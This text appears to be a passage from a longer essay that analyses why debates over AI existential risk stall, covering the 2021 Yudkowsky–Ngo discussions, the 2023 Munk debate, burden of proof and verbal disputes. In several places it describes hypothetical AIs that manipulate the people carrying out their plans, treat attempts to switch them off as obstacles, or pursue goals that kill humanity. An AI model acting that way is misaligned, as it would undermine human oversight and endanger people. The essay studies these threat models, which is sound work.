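Yudkowsky answered with a different detail, that nobody can enlarge a human brain or join several together, but developers can run more and more of an AI. Ngo had looked into that as well and found it less convincing than before, because in 2021 it was difficult to improve a finished network by giving it more computing power. Yudkowsky correctly expected developers to invent designs without this limitation. But Ngo's experience still refutes the claim that more knowledge would reliably move people towards Yudkowsky's view.

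### Why Yudkowsky thought explanation failed

Yudkowsky thought people needed exercises to recognise consequentialism in unfamiliar places, but he had not worked out which exercises to give them. He compared the difficulty to teaching arithmetic. Some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and realise that order never matters in addition, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He also recalled Richard Feynman's story about physics students in Brazil who had learned a rule about polarised light but did not realise that it applied to sunlight reflected off water. When Yudkowsky talked someone out of one flawed idea for a safe AI, they tended to come back with a more complicated version, like an inventor of perpetual motion machines.

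His own understanding came from three examples: human intelligence, evolution, and an unpublished story he had written about a time machine that permits only consistent histories. The machine ends up killing the people who built it, because they would otherwise have prevented the journey. From this he learned that something can steer events towards an outcome without having a mind. A story can be a good way to arrive at a concept, but since he made up the events, they could not have shown him that he was wrong about the world.

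The discussion of planning shows how the explanations failed and how they sometimes worked. Ngo asked why a system that only writes plans for imaginary situations would be dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could make it dangerous by feeding it the real situation, without changing anything inside it. He thought the danger came from the work of finding a plan that succeeds. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that even 1% would be lethal in an AI able to design molecular machines.

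Soares later found a better way to put the idea, comparing a plan that changes history to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and past mirrors. The laser has to correct for everything that might send it off course. People who try to switch the AI off or redirect it are one more disturbance, so they are asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except them. Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY", so a listener could put at least some of the idea into words that he accepted.

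Yudkowsky also deliberately withheld some of his reasons. He had specific ideas about how to build AGI but would not publish them. He said that stating a true theory about AGI's capabilities would do the world a disservice, and that an argument from a false one would be unsound. These reasons were secret rather than tacit, but Ngo could not examine either kind.

### The demand for advance predictions

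On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how anyone could test such an idea. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied on one big abstraction before, in the 2008 debate, when he focused on AIs that improve themselves. AI had since become much more capable without improving itself, largely because developers used far more computing power. Yudkowsky admitted he had missed this possibility, but said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject, and that a sufficiently capable AI would still improve itself very quickly. Ngo replied that the argument had also needed an unstated assumption, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. He suspected that the argument about consequentialism had a similar gap.

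The formal version of Yudkowsky's idea is expected utility theory. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. One argument for the theory is that agents who depart from it waste resources. Yudkowsky's example was someone who trades five apples for an object on Monday, trades the object for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for two apples. That person has lost three apples and gained nothing. He thought that training an AI to solve hard problems would tend to remove such waste, and so produce an AI that behaves roughly as the theory describes.

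Ngo asked what the theory had predicted. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them from making it. Ngo thought these facts too familiar to count for much. Yudkowsky compared them to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex, which nobody finds impressive, even though without evolution creatures might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is important evidence, but said that people also misapply evolutionary psychology. This is hard to detect unless they make predictions in advance, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen.

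Yudkowsky's best reply was that there are only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without saying so. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who can still guess which way is north and walk on, with less confidence than someone with a map. This is a good defence of guessing, but it doesn't settle how much less confident he should be. He put the chance of rescue by a "miracle", his term for a development his model did not lead him to expect, below 10%.

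He did make one relevant prediction about the future, which was that a large network that has learned to solve many new kinds of problems will, by default, give weights to outcomes and to the ways of reaching them, and use these weights to choose between conflicting plans. But Ngo wanted predictions that had already come true.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces public comments in which the argument continued. Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating probability theory like Newton's theory of gravity, which earned trust by predicting the existence of Neptune. People accept probability theory and calculus because the reasoning is valid, and nobody would ask Newton for some valuable object that calculus had produced before letting him apply it to the planets. According to Yudkowsky, Ngo should have asked how anyone knows that a real AI will resemble the abstraction.

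Ngo said he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense. He compared his position to hearing the investor George Soros say that some event follows from "reflexivity", Soros's theory that investors' beliefs change markets, which then change those beliefs. A listener who hasn't absorbed the theory can't tell whether the event really follows from it or whether the theory is an evocative metaphor that would fit almost anything. Ngo would have preferred a full explanation, but Yudkowsky couldn't give him one. He asked instead for impressive advance predictions, in part because he doubted that Soros could produce any. He granted that nobody needs to test calculus this way, because it applies so clearly to planets. He put evolutionary theory between calculus and reflexivity, because people easily get confused when they extend it to culture.

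Yudkowsky was right that a mathematical theory doesn't need a successful prediction like that of Neptune. But he feared that ordinary training will produce machines of a certain kind, which is a claim about the world. The mathematics shows what an agent loses by making inconsistent choices, but not how soon training will remove the inconsistencies or whether an AI that solves difficult problems must have few of them. Answering his own question of whether a real AI will resemble the abstraction therefore requires evidence from real AIs, and successful predictions would be good evidence. Ngo had the stronger argument here, though a lack of such predictions only shows that the idea is unproven.

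### Does optimism depend on vagueness?

In November, Yudkowsky told Shah that people are optimistic about AGI because they describe it so abstractly. When an optimist is asked how powerful "an AGI that just helps humans" is, they picture it handing over complete instructions for building molecular factories, but when asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. A concrete description prevents this switch. If the AI sends instructions for placing trillions of atoms, it is obviously powerful, and humans obviously could not check all the instructions. Yudkowsky said that MIRI was the only group to give concrete examples and also by far the most pessimistic.

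An argument about Covid-19 in the September logs is a fair test of this view. Yudkowsky expected governments to handle AI badly and cited the US Food and Drug Administration, which had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests. Ngo suggested another possible lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He pointed out that the hospitals' tests were well established, that the government's own tests gave bad results, and that the resulting shortage did far more harm than the ban could have prevented. He added that governments as cautious as Ngo's rule implied would also have enforced a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and they had not.

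The details do show that Ngo's rule was too broad, but he had not offered it as his main forecast. He wanted to show that Yudkowsky picked out pessimistic interpretations, and he also gave a concrete example, the severe lockdowns in many countries. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted them or even realised they were an option. Yudkowsky's own rule, that governments will do exactly the wrong thing in some unpredictable way, is as abstract as Ngo's, and almost any failure would fit it.

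The rest of the exchange only partly supports the charge. When Yudkowsky asked what world-saving plan Ngo's safe planner would write, Ngo said he did not have a particular one in mind, which is the kind of gap Yudkowsky was complaining about. But Ngo's theorem prover was among the most concrete proposals in the logs, and Yudkowsky made his largest concession in response to it. One of Yudkowsky's own ideas proved the hardest to explain concretely. After the September session, he said he was a little surprised at how poorly he had stuck to specifics.

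### When to trust a judgement without stated reasons

Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of intuition, while Gary Klein admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses. In a joint 2009 paper, the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to contain regularities that a person could learn, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who looks after premature babies may sense an infection before the blood test comes back, and then learn from the result whether the suspicion was right. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters get much worse feedback, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

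In 2021 nobody had practice at judging a superintelligence, so neither man's intuitions about one met these conditions, though each had related experience. Yudkowsky described a workshop at which a roomful of people spent several days trying to design a system that would let its users switch it off, and others found a flaw in every proposal. This kind of feedback is quick and fairly clear, which is a reason to listen when he says a new proposal has the same flaw, but a weaker reason to believe him about which kind of AI training will produce first. Ngo drew on a decade of results in machine learning, but these came from systems far less general than humans. He also relied on tacit judgements, such as a fairly strong hunch that an AI would not become aware of itself by accident, which he was not sure how to argue for.

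Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and may not notice where their skill ends. Someone skilled at finding flaws in designs may not be skilled at forecasting what developers will build.

Yudkowsky pointed out that superforecasters do well on murky questions, often without a clearly stated theory. But people trust them because of their records. When Ngo asked whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI, Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular. He said that his view of the future did not usually allow such forecasts. In his argument with Hanson, he was right about how widely AI would generalise but failed to foresee how much computing power alone would achieve. This record is too short to justify much confidence in judgements that nobody else can check.

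Ngo's own account gives this explanation some support. At the end of the 14 September conversation, he said he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not changed his mind much. He thought this was plausibly because he had not yet taken the time to absorb them, and he expected to move some way towards Yudkowsky's view once he had, though probably not most of the way. One would expect this if the idea takes practice to grasp, though typed chat may also have been a poor way to teach it.

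But Ngo added that near the end the disagreement had seemed to depend, to a surprising extent, on how fast AI would take off. Soares guessed that Ngo hoped for a period in which AIs were useful enough to transform the economy but not yet dangerous, so that people could learn how to align them, and that Yudkowsky expected hardly any such period. That disagreement can be stated plainly, even if Yudkowsky's side of it rested partly on the idea he could not get across.

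## The view that the sides disagreed about who had to prove what

When Ngo asked for successful predictions, he assumed that Yudkowsky had to support his theory with evidence before others should believe it. Yudkowsky thought disaster was the normal result of building a powerful AI, so he kept asking Ngo for a plan that would avoid it. When each person thinks the other has the burden of proof, they can spend hours finding flaws in each other's case and both conclude that they won.

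If the side that carries the burden of proof fails to make its case, the other view stands, even if nobody has argued for it. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, so a jury that finds neither lawyer convincing has to acquit.

### What to believe and what to do

An acquittal is a decision about what to do with the defendant, so a juror can vote for one and still believe the defendant is probably guilty. A juror who sees a 70% chance of guilt should acquit, because the law treats jailing an innocent person as worse than freeing some guilty ones.

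People who debate AI often don't separate what to believe from how to act. Yudkowsky separated them in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in heavy trucks. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe too speculative to predict is being cautious like the accountant, which doesn't help anyone decide how much to prepare for one.

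Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, complained that all four speakers kept shifting from whether AI poses an existential threat to what governments should do about it. He thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. Similarly, he thinks AI could well cause extinction, but he was weakly against a proposed ban on training very large models.

### The sceptics' demand for a mechanism

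In interviews that Griffiths (2023) conducted before the debate, LeCun compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said it was no surprise that people couldn't imagine how to make a machine safe before anyone had invented it. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed environment and improve them step by step. If they could not make AI safe, they would not build it, just as engineers gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

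Mitchell told Griffiths that extinction was such an extreme claim that people should be very careful about making it. She thought society's many layers of institutions and technology would protect it from a sudden shock. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the stage debate, reports her saying that judgements about the threat should rest on scientific evidence and data. She compared restricting AI because of unfounded speculation to halting vaccines for the same reason. *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* agreed with her that stories of a malevolent or misguided superintelligence had no support in the AI of the time.

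Asking for a mechanism is reasonable, because people have predicted many disasters that never came, and a stated mechanism gives others something to check. But LeCun's turbojet argument also counts against his own confidence. If nobody can judge the safety of a machine that nobody has designed, nobody can promise that it will be safe, as he did. He told Griffiths that he had a potential solution but didn't know whether it worked, because nobody had built it. A few sentences later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

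His prediction that people would abandon unsafe AI needs support too. The AI researcher David Krueger objected that protection from extinction is a common good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it, so companies are likely to provide too little.

Byrnes answered Mitchell's demand for data with a thought experiment. Suppose astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer to Earth each year. Nobody has a mathematical model, tested against past data, of whether the aliens will wipe us out, but it would be absurd to call the chance negligible. A sceptic can fairly reply that the astronomers have seen the ships, while nobody had seen a superintelligence. That is a different objection, about whether superintelligence is coming, and trends in AI are evidence about that even without a tested model of extinction.

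### The demand that builders prove safety

Tegmark wanted AI companies to follow the same rule as drug companies, which have to persuade experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. On stage he went further and asked the sceptics for extraordinary evidence that AI was not a threat.

Commenters on von Wendt's post about the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), also argued over who had to prove what. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof. In another thread, a sceptic defended Mitchell for calling her opponents' views ungrounded speculation. Von Wendt answered that strong claims require strong evidence, and that it was a strong claim to say that two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were talking nonsense about their own technology.

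Both sides accept the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptic finds it extraordinary that a computer program could kill everyone, while von Wendt finds it extraordinary that leading researchers could be so wrong about the danger. They can't use the maxim to settle the dispute, because what seems extraordinary depends on what a person already believes.

LeCun said on stage that nobody could disprove the catastrophe scenarios but that the risk was negligible. In the classic version of this argument, the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find, and said that nobody has to believe in it just because nobody can disprove it. The concerned side replied that there is no evidence of such a teapot but plenty of evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. That evidence shows that superintelligence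 isn't an arbitrary invention like the teapot, but not that it would be dangerous.

### How small a probability is enough?

The case for precaution can be written as a short calculation. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. If C is a fiftieth of L, the precaution is worth taking whenever p is above 2%. Few precautions work perfectly, and one that only halves the risk at the same cost is worth taking when p is above 4%.

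Extinction makes L enormous, especially for people who also count the generations who would never be born, so the threshold can be very low. The concerned therefore need to defend a probability of only a few per cent, while a sceptic who opposes the precaution has to defend one close to zero. Bengio made this argument informally to Griffiths. Researchers might find the missing ingredients of human-level AI within a few years or might need decades, he said, "but can we take a chance?" Krueger advised concerned debaters to explain at the outset that the standard they had to meet was low.

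Byrnes added a reason to doubt probabilities close to zero. He thought nobody should be 99% sure that some advance in AI is more than thirty years away, because deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had been an obscure corner of the field thirty years earlier. He objected equally to being 99% sure that the advance would come sooner.

Tegmark claimed too little when he said, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." A precaution is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds C/L, its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Since any precaution costs something, that threshold is above zero, and the sceptics could grant a nonzero risk without conceding that any precaution was justified. LeCun compared the risk from AI to that from an asteroid, which, by von Wendt's account, Tegmark put at one in 100 million. At those odds, a worthwhile precaution would have to cost less than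 a hundred-millionth of what the catastrophe would destroy.

The main objection to this reasoning is that it seems to justify precautions against any harm that is vast enough, however fanciful. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to torture trillions of people if you refuse. The wallet is worth so little by comparison that C/L is almost zero, so by this reasoning you should apparently hand it over.

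Many concerned participants reply that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Byrnes put the chance of extinction within fifty years above 10% and said that if it were "1-in-a-gazillion" there would be no reason to think about it. Von Wendt agreed that a risk of one in 100 million would be nothing to worry about. A second reply is that vast harms can appear on both sides of the calculation. Max More, for example, warned that too much caution does existential harm of its own. If delaying AI might also deprive humanity of its future, C is no longer small compared with L, and people have to compare the two probabilities.

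These replies preserve the calculation, but they also return part of the burden of proof to the concerned, who can't claim a 2% chance of disaster merely because nobody has ruled it out. If a hundred unrelated imagined disasters were each given 2% on those grounds, there would be an 87% chance of at least one happening. The concerned therefore need positive reasons for an estimate of a few per cent, though they don't need proof.

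### A request for the argument

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument that AGI would bring ruin, preferably one with explicit premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of considerations. Chalmers answered that he saw many relevant points but "no clear central chain of reasoning", as Erhardt reports in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023).

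Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other, and wrote out a version of the argument himself. He argues that a powerful AI will push the world towards outcomes that rank highly in its utility function, which orders outcomes by how much the AI wants them. Because resources are limited, most possible utility functions conflict with human values. Developers will give AIs their goals by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. Erhardt argues that this is an unreliable way to instil goals, because natural selection was a similar process and left humans wanting things other than as many descendants as possible. He concludes that training will most likely give a powerful AI a utility function that conflicts with human values, since the method is unreliable and most of the possible results are bad.

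The last step of this argument has an obvious weak point. A poor archer is unreliable, and most of the places an arrow could land are far from the target, but the arrow still usually lands near it. Training may be unreliable in the same way, so the concerned also have to show that near misses are fatal. Many of them do argue this, on the grounds that human values have many parts and losing any one of them could ruin the outcome.

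Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave Chalmers a different answer in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). His argument is about AIs that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can, and it has five premises:

1. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, such an AI will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake.
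2. Without such breakthroughs, it won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early AIs of this kind capable enough to kill everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the first three premises, early AIs of this kind will very likely kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

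Bensinger called this structure artificial. He said that people who expect ruin were persuaded by many lines of evidence, and that the most important ones differ from person to person and can be hard to put into words. If so, an opponent who refutes one premise may not change anybody's mind. But many lines of evidence are much stronger than one only if they are fairly independent. Ten arguments that all assume an AI will pursue goals in the world count for little more than one if that assumption is wrong.

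### Multiplying the premises

Sceptics often object that arguments like Bensinger's need every premise to be true, which can be unlikely even when each premise looks likely. If six independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 26% (0.8⁶).

The calculation is correct, but premises about AI are rarely independent. If alignment turns out to be difficult, for instance, it becomes more likely that nobody will solve it in time. The right method is to ask how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true. The answer can differ a great deal even if every premise, taken alone, still has an 80% chance:

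| How the six premises are related | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 26% |
| Each later premise has a 95% chance if the earlier ones are true | 62% |
| They are all true or all false together | 80% |

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this arithmetic the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived the first four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought.

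The number of premises is also partly a matter of presentation. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A critic could split each premise into smaller ones without changing the overall probability, provided they estimate the parts correctly. For example, an 80% premise could split into two parts of about 89% each. Giving each part 80% instead would wrongly lower the probability of the original premise to 64%.

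The product also gives the probability of only one route to disaster. Tegmark described three to Griffiths: an AI pursues goals that conflict with ours, someone uses an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible, or companies and governments hand over decisions to AI until people have no control left. If the three routes are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 27%. Correlation between them would weaken the case for concern, because if all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, the total is lower and could be as low as 10%.

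Sceptics also distrust long arguments for reasons other than arithmetic. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* describes a common pattern in which the concerned offer a chain of logic and the sceptics ask for empirical evidence or proven theorems. Philosophers tend to argue in the first way, and engineers and practising scientists in the second. Philosophy gives some grounds for the distrust, because it is full of arguments that have plausible premises but convince few people besides their supporters. The concerned can reply that an unprecedented event is bound to be harder to argue for, which justifies the length of their argument but doesn't make its conclusion more likely.

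Sceptics also rely on chains of assumptions. LeCun's optimism requires that developers find a safe design, that they refuse to build anything unsafe, and that AI used by well-meaning people defeats AI used by people who mean harm. If these were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 51%. There are other routes to a good outcome, such as AI progress stalling, but if he counts those, people concerned about catastrophe can also count several routes to a bad one.

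### Whether mistakes will be recoverable

Later writers have tried to restate the dispute so that a draw doesn't count as a win for either side. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025) points out that Tegmark argued that the risk was above zero and LeCun that it was negligible, so they hardly disagreed about the literal motion. It suggests debating whether to slow down AI research for humanity's sake. That motion is better because both sides would have to argue about the drawbacks and benefits of caution.

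In an essay excerpted in *Five core issues underlying AI debates, a useful classification* (2026), Alex Chalmers says the two sides of the existential risk debate disagree about how to reason under radical uncertainty. One side wants governments to prepare before the danger is clear, because any company that slowed down alone would be overtaken. The other prefers to experiment and adapt. Chalmers thinks most AI debates aren't really about evidence, since nobody has seen the futures they concern.

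That goes too far, because the choice between preparing and adapting depends on the factual question of whether people will survive their first serious mistakes with advanced AI. LeCun wanted to test AI at the level of a mouse and correct its faults before building anything smarter. Tegmark replied on stage that this works for weaker technologies but may not work for one powerful enough to wipe out humanity. If mistakes can be corrected, it makes sense to let developers go ahead until someone demonstrates a danger, but if the first big mistake is final, developers should have to show that their system is safe. Each man assigned the burden of proof according to his own forecast, so they would have had to settle much of the original dispute before they could agree on who had to prove what.

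The forecasting study is a useful test of this explanation because participants answered with numbers, so neither side could win by default. The two groups still hardly moved. Some sceptics may have treated an unproven argument as a reason not to change their forecast, but the groups disagreed before anyone had to decide how to treat such an argument.

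## The view that the sides meant different things by the same words

People can also give opposite answers to a question because they understand it differently. The philosopher William James described a group arguing about whether a man goes around a squirrel. The man walks around a tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. He goes around the squirrel if "go around" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees about how the two of them moved, so the group has no reason to keep arguing once it notices the two meanings.

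In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. Many disputes are only partly verbal, because the sides would still disagree about something else if they agreed on the word's meaning. Agreement can also be merely verbal, when people accept the same sentence but take it to mean different things.

If the participants in debates over AI catastrophe mostly used the same words to mean different things, that would easily explain why nobody changed their mind. They would have agreed on far more than they realised, and further arguments about AI would have been the wrong way to resolve their disagreement.

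### Banning the word

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the sides still disagree about something. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which roughly means that settling it either way would settle the old one too. Two people who disagree over whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree, without that word, about whether he stabbed the victim, so their dispute is about more than language. Two people who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet will probably have nothing left to dispute once they can't say "planet". If the sides state their new disagreement using another word they might understand differently, they ban that word too.

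A variant gives each meaning its own name. If one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is being the ultimate source of one's choices, they can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2. They may then find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, or that they agree about both kinds of freedom.

The test can fail when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in English, people could not state a moral disagreement without it, but the disagreement would still be real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers choose their words with care. The accusation is more plausible against people debating on a stage, who have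 six minutes for an opening statement and less chance to choose their words carefully.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may differ partly because people define it differently. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by 2027, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expected progress towards it to take decades. Aschenbrenner meant something like a remote worker, which joins a company, answers messages and finishes projects that would take a person weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor meant a single general system that can automate most economically valuable tasks. They noted that this bar is high and may keep rising, because AI could push people into new jobs that are harder to automate. If the remote worker arrived in 2027 and the general system in 2050, both forecasts would be right.

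Banning the word probably wouldn't end the argument, though, because people can ask about AI's effects directly. According to the same essay, Christiano saw a 15% chance that by 2030 some AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points to yearly growth in the US. These forecasts don't strictly conflict, different as they sound, because Cowen gave his best guess and Christiano gave the chance of something he thought unlikely. To find out how much they disagree, someone would have to ask both men for the probability of the same event.

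### How the Munk debaters talked past each other

In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes lists five ways in which the four speakers talked past each other:

- They differed over whether to count the work of preventing a disaster. Fires seldom spread through whole cities, so an outsider can say that this isn't much of a problem. A fire chief has to treat it as an extremely serious one, because fires stay small only thanks to fire departments and fire codes. LeCun argued like the outsider when he suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark argued like the fire chief.
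- They drifted into how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. LeCun thought that human-level AI might come within 5 to 20 years, but not from language models, while Mitchell ruled out dangerous AI for the "foreseeable future". The motion mentioned neither subject. Byrnes pointed out that nobody would hesitate to call a giant meteor an existential threat if it were due to hit the earth in 2123.
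- They chose arguments partly for the mood these created. Byrnes gives no example, but Mitchell's comparison with halting vaccines may be one, since it also puts her opponents in the company of people who oppose vaccines.
- They kept turning to government policy, although people can think misinformation is a big problem, for example, without wanting to end free speech.
- They argued about priorities. Mitchell said in both her opening and her closing statement that talk of existential risk was a dangerous distraction from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Byrnes answered that by this logic climate change is a distraction from obesity.

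Byrnes's answer on priorities is too quick, because attention and money are limited and a far-fetched danger can divert them from real dangers. But he also noted that Mitchell's argument works only if the danger is far-fetched, and the debaters had come to discuss whether it is.

Most of the items on this list are changes of subject. A speaker who switches to policy or priorities may mean the same thing by every word as the opponent does but be answering a different question. A moderator could deal with that by repeating the motion, and definitions wouldn't help much. The disagreement over prevention, however, affects what the motion means.

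That motion, as worded in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Chalmers's test would replace "existential threat" with two questions. Would AI cause a catastrophe if nobody worked to prevent one? And will it cause one, given the work that people will actually do? In the table of positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun's answer to the motion is "No, we will keep AI under control". His answer assumes that the work gets done, and it is compatible with thinking that AI would be deadly otherwise.

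But the speakers would still disagree about whether the work will succeed. According to Byrnes, LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build a human-level AI that does as it is told. Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would instead produce AIs that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity, and that this is probably the biggest reason they disagree. LeCun's other arguments also depend on knowing how to build an obedient AI. For example, he expects good people to use powerful good AIs against bad ones, which they can't do if nobody knows how to make a good one. So the dispute over "existential threat" was partly verbal, but it also rested on a disagreement about engineering.

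Chalmers observes that people who agree about what happened in a prison can still have good reason to argue over whether to call it torture, because the word changes what others think of it. Byrnes complained that many people hear "existential threat" as a call for drastic government action. A sceptic who opposes such action has a reason to reject the phrase even when both sides agree on the facts.

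Byrnes found another ambiguity in "common sense". The phrase covers both knowing that mice are smaller than elephants and seeing that it is bad to murder a friend and take his things. An intelligent sociopath knows that other people think murder is wrong, but has no motivation to act on this. Someone who argues that a truly intelligent AI would have common sense, and so would do nothing monstrous, may be switching between the two meanings. If the two sides stop using the phrase, they can ask whether an AI that understands human morality will also follow it. Byrnes expects that it won't, unless researchers make a specific effort and find new technical ideas. In this case the ambiguous phrase had been hiding a disagreement, so clearing it up would make the two sides look further apart.

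### The argument over Shah's summary

The participants in the 2021 MIRI discussions had far more time than the speakers in Toronto and knew each other's work. They still ran into trouble over words when Shah summarised the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for his newsletter and asked both men to check the draft. *Shah and Yudkowsky* includes their emails.

Shah introduced Yudkowsky's case with the words "His main argument is roughly as follows". Yudkowsky asked people to stop calling anything his main argument unless he had called it that himself, because he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions. Shah then asked whether the argument was one of several independent reasons to expect doom, so that losing it would hardly matter, or the core of Yudkowsky's view with some emphases added for Ngo. The question was useful because a critic who doesn't know the answer can't tell what refuting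 the argument would achieve. The published summary, in Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), uses only the phrase "His argument in this dialogue".

Yudkowsky also objected to Shah's sentence predicting catastrophe unless people could somehow limit which goals an AI's plans served. He wrote that this was "not my ontology", meaning that he didn't divide up the problem in those terms. He proposed saying instead that people should expect an existential catastrophe "by default". This changed the meaning, because Shah's sentence allowed for only one kind of solution, and Yudkowsky said that he did not rule out large parts of the space of solutions.

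The dispute over "plausible" was closer to pure confusion about wording. In his draft, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky had called it plausible, but unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than humans. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible", and that asking for a safely weak AI to do world-saving work was like asking for water that isn't wet. Shah explained that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles available. A miracle can be more plausible than others without being plausible, so Yudkowsky hadn't contradicted himself, and Shah had misread him only slightly.

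Ngo also made corrections. He said he had been talking about every system without enough intelligence and agency to destroy the world, including general ones that only answer questions, and he wouldn't call those "narrow AI". He didn't think every AGI could destroy the world, since humans have general intelligence too. He suggested saying that Yudkowsky's claim was about some level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, and that his own was about what people can do with less general or less agentic systems.

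"Agentic" needs Chalmers's test too, because it can mean either that a system wants something or that it carries out actions itself instead of recommending them to people. Shah's draft said that a plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" had wanted its goal. Yudkowsky found this confused, and said he would tell anyone who got stuck on the word to try talking without it, which amounts to Chalmers's test. The two still disagree without the word. Yudkowsky thought that any plan powerful enough to save the world would be about as dangerous if humans carried it out as if the AI did. Shah thought that a plan could cause extinction only if it was so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it led, and that AI might do enough good before its plans became that complicated.

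Shah's list of his remaining disagreements with Yudkowsky makes little use of the contested words and concerns how AI and people will behave. Besides his point about plans, he thought there was a fair chance that AIs would end up with good enough goals without much work on alignment, and he expected people to cooperate somewhat to avoid the riskiest projects. He also expected AI to progress smoothly from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, and thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

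Vocabulary may do more harm between insiders and outsiders. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* repeats Hanson's observation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop an internal language which sceptical outsiders rarely bother to learn. The outsiders then attack the conclusion in general terms without addressing the specific arguments. But the essay comes from a self-described alignment insider who puts the chance of doom at around 5% and objects to many of Yudkowsky's specific arguments. Knowing the language made more precise objections possible, but it did not remove the large disagreement.

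### Counting disagreements in Lex Fridman's interviews

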